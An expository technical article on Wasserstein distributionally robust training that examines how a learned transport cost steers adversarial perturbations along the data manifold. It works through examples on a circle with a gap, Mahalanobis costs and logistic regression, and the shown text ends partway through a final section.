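# Learning the transport cost from data to keep adversarial perturbations near the data manifold

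## Robust training as a game with a transport cost

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization (Wasserstein DRO) trains a model to do well on more than the data at hand. The trainer imagines an adversary who moves the training examples, where each move has a transport cost and the total cost is limited. The trainer then fits the model to the worst data the adversary can produce within that limit. Most work fixes the transport cost in advance as an ordinary distance between inputs. Since 2017, a smaller line of work has estimated it from data, so that turning one realistic input into another has a low cost and producing an input that would never occur has a high one.

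The model is usually a classifier, a function with adjustable parameters θ that takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a label. A loss ℓ_θ(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the right label is y. Neural networks commonly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over θ on n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ).

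That average makes the classifier look better than it is. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) explains that parameters chosen to perform best on one sample tend to perform worse on the next, even when both samples come from the same source. Neural networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are existing inputs with a small change designed to make the classifier err. On images, the change is often too small for a person to see.

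DRO addresses both problems by requiring low loss on every distribution in a set around the data. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when they know only the mean and variance of demand.

### Moving probability at a price

Pₙ is the distribution that puts probability 1/n on each of the n training examples. The adversary replaces Pₙ with another distribution P. Moving one unit of probability from x to x′ has a transport cost c(x, x′), which is never negative and is zero when x′ = x.

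The usual picture is of two piles of sand, one in the shape of Pₙ and one in the shape of P. A transport plan π says how much sand goes from each place in the first pile to each place in the second. Many plans do the job, and the optimal transport discrepancy is the bill for the cheapest:

D_c(P, Pₙ) = min over plans π of the average of c(x, x′) under π.

When c is the p-th power of a distance, the p-th root of this number is the p-Wasserstein distance, which gives the method its name. People also use the name when c is not a power of a distance.

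The adversary's budget δ caps the bill. All distributions P with D_c(P, Pₙ) ≤ δ together form the uncertainty set, and the trainer solves

min over θ of { max over P with D_c(P, Pₙ) ≤ δ of the expected loss E_P[ℓ_θ(X, Y)] }.

This is a zero-sum game in which the trainer moves first. The adversary sees θ and chooses the worst-case distribution, which is the one in the uncertainty set that gives this classifier the highest expected loss.

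Another way to measure how far P is from Pₙ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. It is infinite if P puts weight on a point where Pₙ has none, so an adversary limited by it can only reweight the training examples. Transport also lets the adversary use inputs that are not in the training set, such as adversarial examples.

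An example has a label as well as an input, and an adversary who could relabel a picture of a cat as a dog would raise the loss without teaching the classifier anything useful. The standard remedy, which both Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, and Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, adopt, is to make label changes infinitely expensive:

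c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = c(x, x′) if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise.

Any plan that changes the label with positive probability then has infinite transport cost, so a plan within a finite budget can move only the inputs.

### The dual: one price for every example

A maximum over all distributions within budget looks hopeless to compute. Duality turns it into something much smaller. Under mild conditions (a continuous loss and cost suffice), the worst-case expected loss equals

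min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + (1/n) Σᵢ max over u of [ℓ_θ(u, yᵢ) − λ c(xᵢ, u)] }.

For a given penalty λ per unit of transport cost, each example moves independently to the point u that maximizes the loss minus λ times the transport cost. The chosen λ minimizes the average of these maxima plus λδ, where δ is the transport budget.

Half of the theorem has a short proof. If a plan's average transport cost is at most δ, then its expected loss is at most that loss plus λ times the difference between δ and the average cost. This sum is at most the expression in braces, so every λ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. The theorem adds that the best λ gives the worst-case expected loss exactly.

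One point on a line shows the machinery. Put a single training input at x₁ = 1, let the loss be 7u at position u, let the cost be the squared distance (u − 1)², and let δ = 0.04. For a given λ the adversary maximises 7u − λ(u − 1)². The derivative vanishes at u = 1 + 7/(2λ), where the net gain is 7 + 49/(4λ). The trainer's bound is therefore

0.04λ + 7 + 49/(4λ),

which is smallest at λ = 17.5. There it equals 0.7 + 7 + 0.7 = 8.4, and the adversary has moved the point by 7/35 = 0.2. The direct route agrees: a budget of 0.04 buys a squared distance of 0.04, hence a move of 0.2, hence 1.4 of extra loss. A price of 10 would have given the looser bound 8.625.

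The same budget means something else under another cost. With the plain distance |u − 1|, a budget of 0.04 buys a move of only 0.04 and the worst loss is 7.28. (Papers that work with squared distances often state the budget as a radius, 0.2 in this example, instead of as the average cost 0.04.)

### A fixed radius or a shared budget

Ordinary adversarial training has no common purse. It gives every example the same radius r and trains on the worst input within that radius, one example at a time:

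min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over u with distance(u, xᵢ) ≤ r of ℓ_θ(u, yᵢ).

This too is Wasserstein DRO. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann write it with a transport cost of 0 for moves up to r and 1 for longer moves, and a budget of zero. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves that the worst case over distributions then splits into a separate worst case inside each ball. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) includes three widely used training methods, PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, as special cases.

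A shared budget constrains only the average squared distance, so the adversary can move examples further where the loss is steeper and less elsewhere. If we add a second training point to the line, with a different label and a loss that climbs by 1 per unit instead of 7, a fixed radius of 0.2 raises the two losses by 1.4 and 0.2, or 0.8 on average. With a shared budget of 0.04, the optimal penalty drops to λ = 12.5, and the first point moves by 7/25 = 0.28 and the second by 1/25 = 0.04. The average squared distance is still (0.0784 + 0.0016)/2 = 0.04, but the average loss rises by 1.0 instead of 0.8.

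*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives the general version for small budgets. The loss grows in proportion to the average size of its gradient over the examples when each input can move by at most a fixed radius, and in proportion to the root mean square of that size when the inputs share a budget of squared distance. The second increase is never smaller, because an adversary who may move the inputs by up to r on root-mean-square average can always choose to move each by at most r.

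Bai and colleagues tested how much this matters for real networks using leading entries of RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers built to withstand fixed-radius attacks. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers attacked the classifiers first with a fixed radius and then with a shared budget of the same nominal size.

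| How the attack measures a change to an image | Accuracy under a fixed radius | Accuracy under a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value (8/255) | 57.66% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean distance (1/2) | 75.78% | 61.69% |

Networks hardened against the fixed-radius attack were therefore 12 to 14 points less accurate against an attack with a budget shared across images. This drop appeared only when the attack used a loss that ignores images already misclassified. With cross-entropy, accuracy under the shared budget was 61.32% and 74.62%, about the same as under the fixed-radius attack, presumably because the attack kept using its budget on images that were already misclassified. Any particular attack gives only an upper bound on accuracy, and one that allocates the budget better might lower it further.

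Sharing a budget is also awkward in training, which handles a small batch of examples at a time. The algorithm in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) sets a budget for each batch by multiplying the overall budget by the ratio of the batch's root-mean-square gradient to a running estimate of the same quantity for the whole dataset. Batches of sensitive images therefore get larger budgets.

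### Fixing the price instead of the budget

Deep learning mostly uses the shared budget in a different form, which goes back to Sinha and colleagues. They fixed the penalty λ instead of prescribing δ, and minimised the average over examples of max over u of [ℓ_θ(u, yᵢ) − λ c(xᵢ, u)]. Training alternates between using gradient ascent from a real example to find a nearby u whose loss is high after the penalty is subtracted, and taking an ordinary descent step on the parameters as if u were the training example. The procedure took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

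For a suitable λ, the penalised adversary does the same thing as the budgeted one. But, as Peyré notes, the two problems differ for an arbitrary fixed λ, and the budget the adversary actually uses is known only afterwards. A large λ makes the inner maximisation easy but also keeps the perturbations small. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue that the values of λ which guarantee an easy problem keep the moved points so close to the data that robust training approaches ordinary training.

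They also note that, because D_c is the minimum cost over all transport plans, a worst-case adversary with a squared Euclidean cost never sends two examples to destinations if swapping those destinations would lower the total cost. Ordinary adversarial training moves each example without regard to the others, and in two or more dimensions this can make the transport cost higher than necessary.

Sinha and colleagues mostly used squared norms for the transport cost c, but they recognized that it could encode more information. For instance, if we know that an attacker can tamper with only one patch of an image, we can design c by hand to assign infinite cost to any change outside that patch.

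### Centre, size and shape

A trainer can use data to choose the centre, size and shape of an uncertainty set. Data determine the centre whenever the trainer builds the set around Pₙ. Blanchet and colleagues choose the size δ by cross-validation, trying several budgets and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples. The shape depends on c, which sets the transport cost of each move. When Blanchet and colleagues proposed learning c from the training data, they knew of no earlier work that had used data to choose anything but the centre.

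The right shape depends on where real inputs lie. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. The common assumption is that real images lie, at least roughly, on a curved set of much lower dimension (the data manifold) inside the full input space (the ambient space).

The simplest case is a circle of radius 1, a one-dimensional manifold whose ambient space is the plane. At the point (1, 0), the tangent direction runs along the circle and is vertical. The normal direction leaves the circle at a right angle and is horizontal. A step of 0.1 in the normal direction ends 0.1 away from the circle, while a step of 0.1 in the tangent direction ends at (1, 0.1), only about 0.005 away. The normal step is therefore an off-manifold perturbation, and the tangential step is nearly an on-manifold one, meaning a change that keeps the input among the possible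 data. This is true only of short tangential steps, because one of length 1 ends at (1, 1), about 0.41 away from the circle.

The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the manifold. Opposite points of the unit circle are 2 apart in a straight line and π, about 3.14, apart along the arc. The difference is much larger if the circle has a small gap whose two ends are 0.2 apart and have opposite labels. If the transport cost is squared straight-line distance, the adversary can move a point across the gap at a cost of 0.04. If it is squared geodesic distance, the point has to go around the circle, a distance of about 6.08, and the cost is about 37. Blanchet and colleagues illustrate their proposal with similar data along a curve in the plane, where some negative examples are close to positive ones in a straight line but far from them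 along the curve.

If the transport cost is geodesic distance, the adversary uses its budget to move along the manifold, among inputs that could really occur. But geodesic distance is defined only between points on the manifold, and the trainer doesn't know the manifold. A usable cost must also assign a value, finite or infinite, to inputs off the manifold, and the trainer has to estimate that value from the examples. Blanchet and colleagues took the tools for this from metric learning, which estimates a distance from pairs of examples that should be close and pairs that should be far apart.

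## How the cost decides where the adversary goes and which examples matter

Labelling the examples on the circle with a gap shows which ones matter under each transport cost. The gap, where no data ever occur, runs from −0.1 to 0.1 radians, measured anticlockwise from the point (1, 0). Examples on the upper half of the circle are positive, and examples on the lower half are negative. A classifier that labels everything above the horizontal axis positive and everything below it negative makes no mistakes. Its boundary crosses the circle in the middle of the gap and again at angle π, on the far left, where positive and negative examples meet.

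### Across the gap or around the circle

Suppose two examples, A and B, are both positive. A is at angle 0.1, on the upper edge of the gap, and B is at angle π − 0.05, just above the place where the labels change. The adversary cannot alter labels, so moving either example below the axis produces a mistake.

| | A (angle 0.1) | B (angle π − 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance to the boundary | 0.10 | 0.05 |
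| Distance along the data to the label change | 3.04 | 0.05 |
| Squared straight-line cost | 0.00997 | 0.0025 |
| Squared geodesic cost | 9.25 | 0.0025 |

For A, the squared geodesic cost is about 930 times the squared straight-line cost, and for B the two are almost equal. An example is critical if a small budget is enough to turn it into a mistake. Both examples are critical under the straight-line cost, but only B is critical under the geodesic cost.

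Because the examples share a budget, raising the cost of moving A also affects the others. Suppose that the examples cover the circle evenly outside the gap, that the average budget δ is 0.001, and that the adversary wants as many mistakes as possible. Its best plan is to start with the examples that have the lowest cost to turn into mistakes. With squared straight-line distance, the adversary turns 8.0% of the examples into mistakes and uses 45% of the budget at the gap. With squared geodesic distance, it turns 6.9% into mistakes, all of them around π. The budget no longer used at the gap lets the adversary reach further into the data on the left, to examples 0.21 from the label change instead of 0.17.

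The examples at the limit of that reach also have the highest transport cost. Moving an example that lies 0.20 from the label change costs 16 times as much as moving B. Bai and colleagues give the same intuition for image classifiers, where an attacker with a shared budget can change the images near the boundary slightly and use more of the budget on those further away.

The choice of cost also affects where the trainer puts the boundary. If we tilt the boundary around (−1, 0) until it crosses the circle at angle 0.09 instead of 0, the classifier still makes no mistakes on the data, but A is now only 0.01 from the boundary in a straight line. A trainer who faces the straight-line adversary will therefore prefer the horizontal boundary. If the adversary instead faces the geodesic cost and the loss counts mistakes, the trainer has no reason to prefer either boundary, because A is still 3.04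 from the label change along the data. The trainer may then choose the tilted boundary, which is harmless if every future input lies on the circle but leaves A vulnerable if a real attacker can move it off the circle.

How far the two costs can diverge depends on how close the manifold comes to itself. The reach of a set is the largest distance r such that every point less than r away from the set has a single nearest point on it. Boissonnat, Lieutier and Wintraecken (2019), in *The reach, metric distortion, geodesic convexity and the variation of tangent spaces*, proved that two points of the set at a straight-line distance d < 2r have a geodesic distance of at most

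2r · arcsin(d / 2r),

which is the length of the arc between two such points on a circle of radius r. This is never more than π/2 times d, so the squared geodesic cost is at most about 2.5 times the squared straight-line cost. For much shorter moves the costs nearly coincide: at d = r/2 the squares differ by about 2%.

A 930-fold difference therefore requires a bottleneck, a place where separate parts of the manifold face each other across empty space. Lieutier and Wintraecken show in *Manifolds of Positive Reach, Differentiability, Tangent Variation, and Attaining the Reach* that the reach is the smaller of two numbers, the smallest radius at which the manifold bends and half the width of its narrowest bottleneck. The circle has radius 1, so its reach would be 1 without the gap, but the ends of the gap are 0.2 apart, which reduces the reach to 0.10.

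It is harder to say whether real data have many such bottlenecks. Huang and Ding (2025), in *An Effective Manifold-Based Optimization Method for Distributionally Robust Classification*, illustrate one with a 1 and a 5 from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The two images are fairly close in a straight line but far apart along the data. However, the illustration is a three-dimensional t-SNE plot, and t-SNE keeps neighbours together without preserving longer distances. The plot makes the idea plausible but doesn't show how often such bottlenecks occur in pixel space.

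### How a small budget divides among the examples

With a very small budget, the adversary cannot cross any gap, so the direction of each move is what matters. The Mahalanobis metric is a convenient way to assign a cost to each direction. It measures the distance between x and x′ as √((x − x′)ᵀΛ(x − x′)), where the matrix Λ sets those costs. If Λ is diagonal with entries 1 and 10, a step along the second axis has ten times the squared cost of an equal step along the first.

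Let gᵢ be the loss gradient at example i, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each coordinate of the input. A small move Δ raises the loss by about gᵢᵀΔ. At a penalty of λ per unit of squared Mahalanobis distance, the adversary chooses Δ to maximise

gᵢᵀΔ − λ ΔᵀΛΔ.

The derivative is zero when gᵢ = 2λΛΔ, so the best move is

Δᵢ = Λ⁻¹gᵢ / (2λ).

The inverse matrix Λ⁻¹ shrinks the move in expensive directions. The move has a transport cost of gᵢᵀΛ⁻¹gᵢ/(4λ²) and raises the loss by gᵢᵀΛ⁻¹gᵢ/(2λ). Write sᵢ for gᵢᵀΛ⁻¹gᵢ and S for its average over the examples. Since λ is the same for everyone, example i takes a share of the budget proportional to sᵢ. The average cost equals δ when λ = ½√(S/δ), and at that price the average loss rises by

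√(δS) = √(δ · average of gᵢᵀΛ⁻¹gᵢ).

For the two points on a line in the previous section, S is (49 + 1)/2 = 25. The formulas give the same penalty and rise in loss as before, and 98% of the budget goes to the steeper point.

Multiplying Λ by a constant has the same effect as dividing δ by that constant. Only the relative weights in Λ change the directions and the shares, and the trainer can adjust for the overall scale of a learned cost when choosing δ.

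Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, proved the corresponding result for a wide class of distances, stating the budget as a radius (here √δ). They also showed that, as the budget grows from zero, the worst-case loss of the best robust classifier rises at the same initial rate as that of the ordinary classifier, so refitting the classifier does not help at this order. If several ordinary classifiers fit equally well, the rate is that of the least sensitive one.

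An example's influence on training depends on how its move changes the parameter update, as well as on its share of the budget. The trainer updates the parameters using the loss at the moved input, and moving the input by Δᵢ changes that update by approximately MᵢΔᵢ, where the matrix Mᵢ records how the slope of the loss in each parameter varies with the input. In Bartl and colleagues' formula, the trained parameters shift, to first order, by an amount that depends on the average of MᵢΔᵢ. An example that moves further therefore tends to affect the trained parameters more, but only if its move changes which parameters are best. The formula assumes an optimum at which the average loss curves upward in every parameter direction, which large neural networks usually lack.

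### Counting only the slope along the data

Two examples, C and D, lie where the manifold runs horizontally. The loss has gradient (3, 4) at C and (3, 0) at D. Both have a tangential slope of 3, but C also has a slope of 4 in the normal direction, so its loss climbs fastest in a direction that leaves the manifold.

With ordinary squared distance, s is 9 + 16 = 25 for C and 9 for D, so C takes 74% of the budget. If the adversary can only move along the manifold, the 4 has no effect and each example takes half. Transport costs between these two extremes give the following results for a budget of 0.01.

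| Squared cost of a normal step, relative to a tangential one | Share of C | Share of D | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary distance) | 74% | 26% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 59% | 41% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 54% | 46% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Infinite (tangential moves only) | 50% | 50% | 0.30 |

Most of the change happens by the time normal steps cost ten times as much, so a learned cost need not forbid them altogether. With ordinary distance, C moves by (0.07, 0.10) and D by (0.07, 0), while with tangential moves only, both move by (0.10, 0). Nothing about D has changed, but the adversary pushes it further because it no longer uses up the budget moving C in the normal direction. Each example keeps its probability of 1/n throughout, unlike in methods that explicitly reweight the examples.

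Even the choice among ordinary distances matters. If the cost is the square of the largest change to any coordinate, the general formula of Bai and colleagues uses the sum of the gradient's absolute entries instead of its length. This sum is 7 for C and 3 for D, so C's share is 84%. The adversary then changes both coordinates of C by the same amount, because once one coordinate has changed, changing the other by as much adds nothing to the cost.

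The theorem of Bartl and colleagues allows infinite transport costs, so it covers an adversary that can move only in one fixed set of directions. On a curved manifold, the allowed directions differ from point to point. The calculation still works example by example because the gradient of the loss on a manifold is the ordinary gradient projected onto the tangent directions, a fact Huang and Ding use in their method. An example's share is proportional to the squared length of this projection. An example with gradient (0, 5) would get the same share as C under ordinary distance, but no share if the manifold is horizontal.

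The loss function matters as much as the cost, since it determines gᵢ. For a linear classifier with logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), the slope is largest on examples that the classifier gets wrong. If the score is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, an example with score −2 has a squared gradient about 55 times that of an example with score 2. Under any single Λ, it also takes about 55 times as much of the budget, although the classifier already gets it wrong.

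ReDLR, the loss Bai and colleagues used to make their attack ignore misclassified images, avoids this because it is constant on those images. A constant loss cannot help the network correct them, so *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* uses ReDLR only to create the perturbations and updates the network with cross-entropy. Comparisons of two learned costs should therefore use the same attack loss, since a difference in shares could otherwise come from the loss.

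The analysis so far treats the loss as linear. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives the next term, which adds the effect of the loss's curvature along the moves already found. If a single example has slope 7 and second derivative 10, a move of 0.2 raises the loss by 1.4 from the slope and ½ × 10 × 0.04 = 0.2 from the curvature. Larger budgets therefore favour examples whose loss curves upward. The theorem assumes that no single point has positive probability, whereas the training distribution Pₙ puts all its probability on individual points. Its simplest sufficient condition is a strongly concave loss, but the logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex in the input. So for classifiers, the correction is a guide to what happens beyond the smallest budgets, and the theorem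 does not guarantee its accuracy.

The small-budget rule also doesn't account for the gap. Suppose the circle's classifier has a logistic loss with a score of ten times the height above the axis, and only A and B share the budget. A receives 34% under ordinary distance and 34% when only the tangential part of the slope counts. The two shares match because the loss changes only vertically and the circle is almost vertical at both points, so the slope has almost no normal part to remove. A tangential step of 0.1 from A, at a cost of 0.01, ends almost exactly in the middle of the gap. The geodesic cost rules out this step because the manifold ends at A. A cost that uses only the local tangent directions can still allow it, even if those directions are all correct.

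### The picture behind the 2017 proposal

Blanchet and colleagues concluded from their picture of data along a curve that, with a geodesic-like cost, the adversary will use its budget mostly along the manifold. The calculations above support this. Blanchet and colleagues also expected from the picture that examples whose neighbours along the manifold have the same label "will naturally carry significant impact in testing performance".

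If this means that the adversary will concentrate on such examples, the circle is evidence against it. The example at the top, (0, 1), has positive neighbours on both sides. Moving it to the boundary has a squared cost of 1 in a straight line and about 2.5 along the data, so the geodesic cost makes it harder to get misclassified. The same cost puts A, whose neighbours along the data are also all positive, practically out of reach. Instead, the examples near π, whose neighbours include both labels, gain importance.

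The small-budget rule does not support that reading either, because it depends on the slope of the loss and not on the neighbours' labels. Deep inside a region with one label, a well-trained classifier is confident and its loss is nearly flat, so the adversary uses little of its budget on the examples there under either cost. It uses a lot on them only if the classifier's output still varies along the manifold even though the label stays the same.

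That exception suggests a better reading of the claim, which is that examples with like-labelled neighbours can improve test performance because the adversary can move them without making their labels false. The adversary will not necessarily choose those examples. Suppose the classifier wrongly predicts the negative label on part of the upper half of the circle. An adversary that moves along the data will push nearby positive examples into that part, where their positive label is still correct. Training on them corrects a mistake that would also have affected future test examples. Training on examples moved across the true label boundary instead introduces mistakes. In the calculation with a budget of 0.001, the classifier was perfect, and every apparent mistake the geodesic adversary produced came from moving an example across that boundary, so the classifier's answer was right and the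 example's original label was no longer correct.

A different kind of cost could steer the adversary towards them. Elsewhere in the paper, Blanchet and colleagues describe a cost that is high for moves that substantially affect the response, so approaching a label change would carry a high cost. Geodesic distance lacks this property, since B is 0.05 from the label change by either measure. The proposal therefore has two aims, to keep the adversary on the data and to keep it away from label changes, and a cost can achieve one without the other.

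Blanchet and colleagues said they would give a quantitative example of the picture later in the paper, but the 2017 version contains none. It continues with theorems about regularisation and computation, and with tests on standard data sets. They said the same in the version for the 2019 Winter Simulation Conference, which also lacks the example.

Their tests could not easily have shown the effect either, because they used linear classifiers. A linear classifier computes its score from a single weight vector β, so every gradient is a multiple of β, gᵢ = aᵢβ. Each example's share of the budget is then proportional to aᵢ² · βᵀΛ⁻¹β, and the factor containing Λ is the same for every example. For given weights, a single Mahalanobis matrix therefore changes how much damage a small budget does, but not how the budget is divided among the examples. It can change the division only indirectly, if training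 with it produces different weights. Better test results in such an experiment may be good evidence for the learned cost, but not for this explanation of why it works. This argument does not apply to a variant in which they measured distance after a quadratic transformation of the inputs.

### Where the classes touch

If the gap is closed, data cover the whole circle and the labels change at angle 0 as well as at π. A is still 0.10 from the nearest label change in a straight line, but its distance along the data falls from 3.04 to 0.10. With a budget of 0.001, the mistake-counting adversary now turns 10.7% of the examples into mistakes under either cost, half on each side of the circle. The geodesic cost removes no critical example, because each one is already close to the other class along the data.

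The theorem about the reach generalizes this. If the straight-line distance to the nearest point of the other class is less than twice the reach, the squared geodesic cost of moving there is at most 2.5 times the straight-line cost. For classes that touch, the ratio approaches 1 near the boundary. A geodesic cost can therefore make an example much safer only if the other class is close across empty space but far along the data. The number of such examples depends on the data set. On the circle with the gap, they accounted for the 30% of the straight-line adversary's mistakes that came from the two edges.

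The trainer has to judge from a sample whether the classes touch, and can wrongly conclude that they do or that they don't. A common way to estimate geodesic distance is to link each example to its nearest few neighbours and add up the lengths of the links along the shortest path. If the examples on the circle with the gap are about 0.05 apart and each is linked to its five nearest neighbours, the two ends of the gap are linked to each other. The estimated distance from A to the nearest negative example is then 0.2 instead of more than 3, and the learned cost allows the shortcut across the gap that it was supposed to prevent.

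*Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (2024) describes a method for finding such links. It first selects links with strongly negative curvature, which here means that the neighbours of one end are far from the neighbours of the other. Some good links also have this property, so the method temporarily removes all the selected links and measures the shortest remaining path between the two ends of each. It deletes a link only if that path is too long. On the circle, the remaining path would be 6.08 for a link of 0.2. In the experiments of *Sobolev--Ricci Curvature* (2026), removing every link above a length threshold did not reliably separate the shortcuts from the good links.

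The opposite mistake is to treat a gap caused by chance in sampling as a real gap in the manifold. If 122 examples fell at random on a complete circle, we would expect two or three empty stretches of at least 0.2 radians. Deleting the link across such a stretch means that the distance between its two ends is measured the long way around the circle. If the labels change within that stretch, the learned cost of moving A to the other class will be 9.25 when the true cost is 0.01, and training will give too little weight to the part of the boundary with the fewest examples.

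## Learning one metric from labelled pairs

Blanchet and colleagues' 2017 method fits one Mahalanobis matrix Λ to the whole training set instead of estimating distances along the data. It uses the labels to decide which directions should have a high transport cost. The fitting step comes from metric learning. In *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information* (2002), Xing, Jordan and colleagues posed it as a convex optimisation problem, where every local optimum is global, for users who can identify pairs of examples that belong together.

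The trainer first standardises the inputs and sorts pairs of training examples into two sets. A pair is similar if the two examples are near neighbours with the same label, and dissimilar if their labels differ. The trainer then solves

minimise over Λ: the sum over similar pairs of (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀΛ(xᵢ − xⱼ),

subject to: the sum over dissimilar pairs of (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀΛ(xᵢ − xⱼ) ≥ 1,

where Λ must be positive semidefinite, so that no squared distance is negative. The 1 is arbitrary, because it sets only the overall scale of Λ, for which δ can compensate. The squared distance under Λ becomes the transport cost between inputs with the same label, and label changes keep their infinite cost. Finally the trainer chooses δ by five-fold cross-validation.

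Suppose that only the first of two input coordinates affects the label. Near neighbours with the same label will differ mostly in the second coordinate, while examples with different labels will also differ in the first. Blanchet and colleagues expect the fitted metric to assign a high transport cost to changes in the first coordinate and a low one to changes in the second. This should discourage the adversary from making changes that alter the label, but it has no obvious connection with keeping perturbed examples near the data manifold.

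### The cost as a penalty on the weights

For logistic regression, the robust training problem turns into something familiar. The classifier computes a score βᵀx, the label y is 1 or −1, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−yβᵀx)). Blanchet and colleagues state that the worst-case expected loss equals

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢβᵀxᵢ)) + δ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}, where ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹} = √(βᵀΛ⁻¹β).

So the adversary disappears, and what remains is ordinary logistic regression plus a penalty on the size of the weights.

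The proof uses the dual, with the plain distance under Λ as the cost. A move Δ changes the score by βᵀΔ, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹} times the length of Δ under Λ, with equality when Δ is a multiple of Λ⁻¹β. (The paper's appendix gives a different condition for equality, apparently because it omits the square roots of the two matrices.) The logistic loss never changes faster than the score, so each unit of distance adds less than ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹} to the loss. If the penalty λ is at least ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}, the adversary therefore gains nothing by moving an example. If λ is smaller, the adversary can gain without limit, because the loss on a badly misclassified point grows almost as fast as the score falls. The smallest λ that keeps the dual finite is therefore ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}, and the term λδ becomes δ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}.

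If Λ = diag(4, 0.25) and β = (1, 1), a step along the first axis has 16 times the squared cost of an equal step along the second. Since βᵀΛ⁻¹β = 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, the penalty norm is 2.06, compared with 1.41 for ordinary distance. The adversary changes the score at the lowest cost by moving along Λ⁻¹β = (0.25, 4). It therefore moves 16 times as far along the second, uninformative axis as along the first, and the movement along the second axis produces 94% of the change in score.

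The trainer's best response is to rely less on the second axis. The weight vectors (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) have the same Euclidean length as (1, 1), but their penalty norms are 0.71 and 2.83, respectively.

When Λ is diagonal, the norm is √(Σₖ βₖ²/Λₖₖ), which penalises each weight at its own rate. This is known as adaptive regularisation. Blanchet and colleagues note that statisticians often set Λₖₖ close to zero for a feature with little explanatory power, to force its weight towards zero. Metric learning can estimate these rates from the data.

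However, the theorem's proof for logistic regression uses the plain distance, although the stated cost is the squared distance, and the two give different answers. Suppose β = (1, 1) classifies a single example correctly with a score of 2. If the transport cost is the plain distance and the adversary's budget is 0.1, the worst-case loss rises by 0.1 × 2.06 = 0.206. With the squared distance and the matching budget of 0.01, it rises by only 0.027. In their 2024 survey, Kuhn and colleagues give a penalty of this kind, with √δ in place of the radius δ, as an upper bound for squared costs. They prove that this kind of penalty is exact for plain distances when the loss is convex and its slope is bounded.

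Blanchet and colleagues prove a companion result for linear regression, where the squared cost is the right one. The worst-case root-mean-square error is the ordinary one plus √δ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}. Moving example i by Δᵢ changes its prediction error by βᵀΔᵢ, and the root mean square of these changes is at most √δ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹}. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square error can rise by no more than that. The adversary reaches this bound by moving every example along Λ⁻¹β in proportion to its error.

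### A little probability, very far away

The plain-distance adversary does so much more damage to the example with score 2 because it can split the example's probability. A budget of 0.1 lets it move all of the probability by 0.1, a tenth of it by 1, or a thousandth of it by 100. The logistic loss is steeper beyond the boundary than near a correctly classified point, so moving a small part of the probability a long way raises the expected loss more than moving all of it a short way.

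| Fraction of the probability moved | Distance moved, under Λ | Displacement along the second axis | Rise in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 19 | 0.185 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 194 | 0.204 |

The rise approaches 0.206 but never reaches it. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) uses a similar sequence of two-point distributions to show that some of these problems have no worst-case distribution. Kuhn and colleagues showed in 2019 that this is the rule for plain distances and convex losses with bounded slope. In that setting, any sequence of distributions that approaches the worst case must send a shrinking amount of probability to infinity.

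This weakens the idea that the adversary searches near the data. With standardised inputs, a displacement of 194 is 194 standard deviations, far beyond any real example. The formula δ‖β‖_{Λ⁻¹} is still a sensible penalty that depends on the shape of Λ, but it is not evidence that the classifier has trained on plausible inputs, because the perturbations that justify it are either absurdly large or vanishingly small. Some of the same researchers acknowledged this a year later in *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang, 2018), which calls the worst case for such losses degenerate and describes it as moving an infinitesimal mass towards infinity or moving none.

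The squared cost makes it less effective to move a small fraction of the probability very far. Moving a fraction ε a distance D has a transport cost of εD² and adds at most about εD times the penalty norm to the loss, so under a fixed budget the gain shrinks as D grows. The adversary does best by moving many examples a modest distance, and its small-budget behaviour follows the shares worked out in the previous section. A trainer who wants perturbed examples near the real ones should therefore keep the squared cost, even though that means giving up the closed form. Blanchet and colleagues developed a smoothing algorithm that works without it.

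### Why the published fit uses only one direction

The theorem assumes that Λ is positive definite, meaning that a step in any direction has a positive transport cost, but the pair problem as published almost never produces such a matrix.

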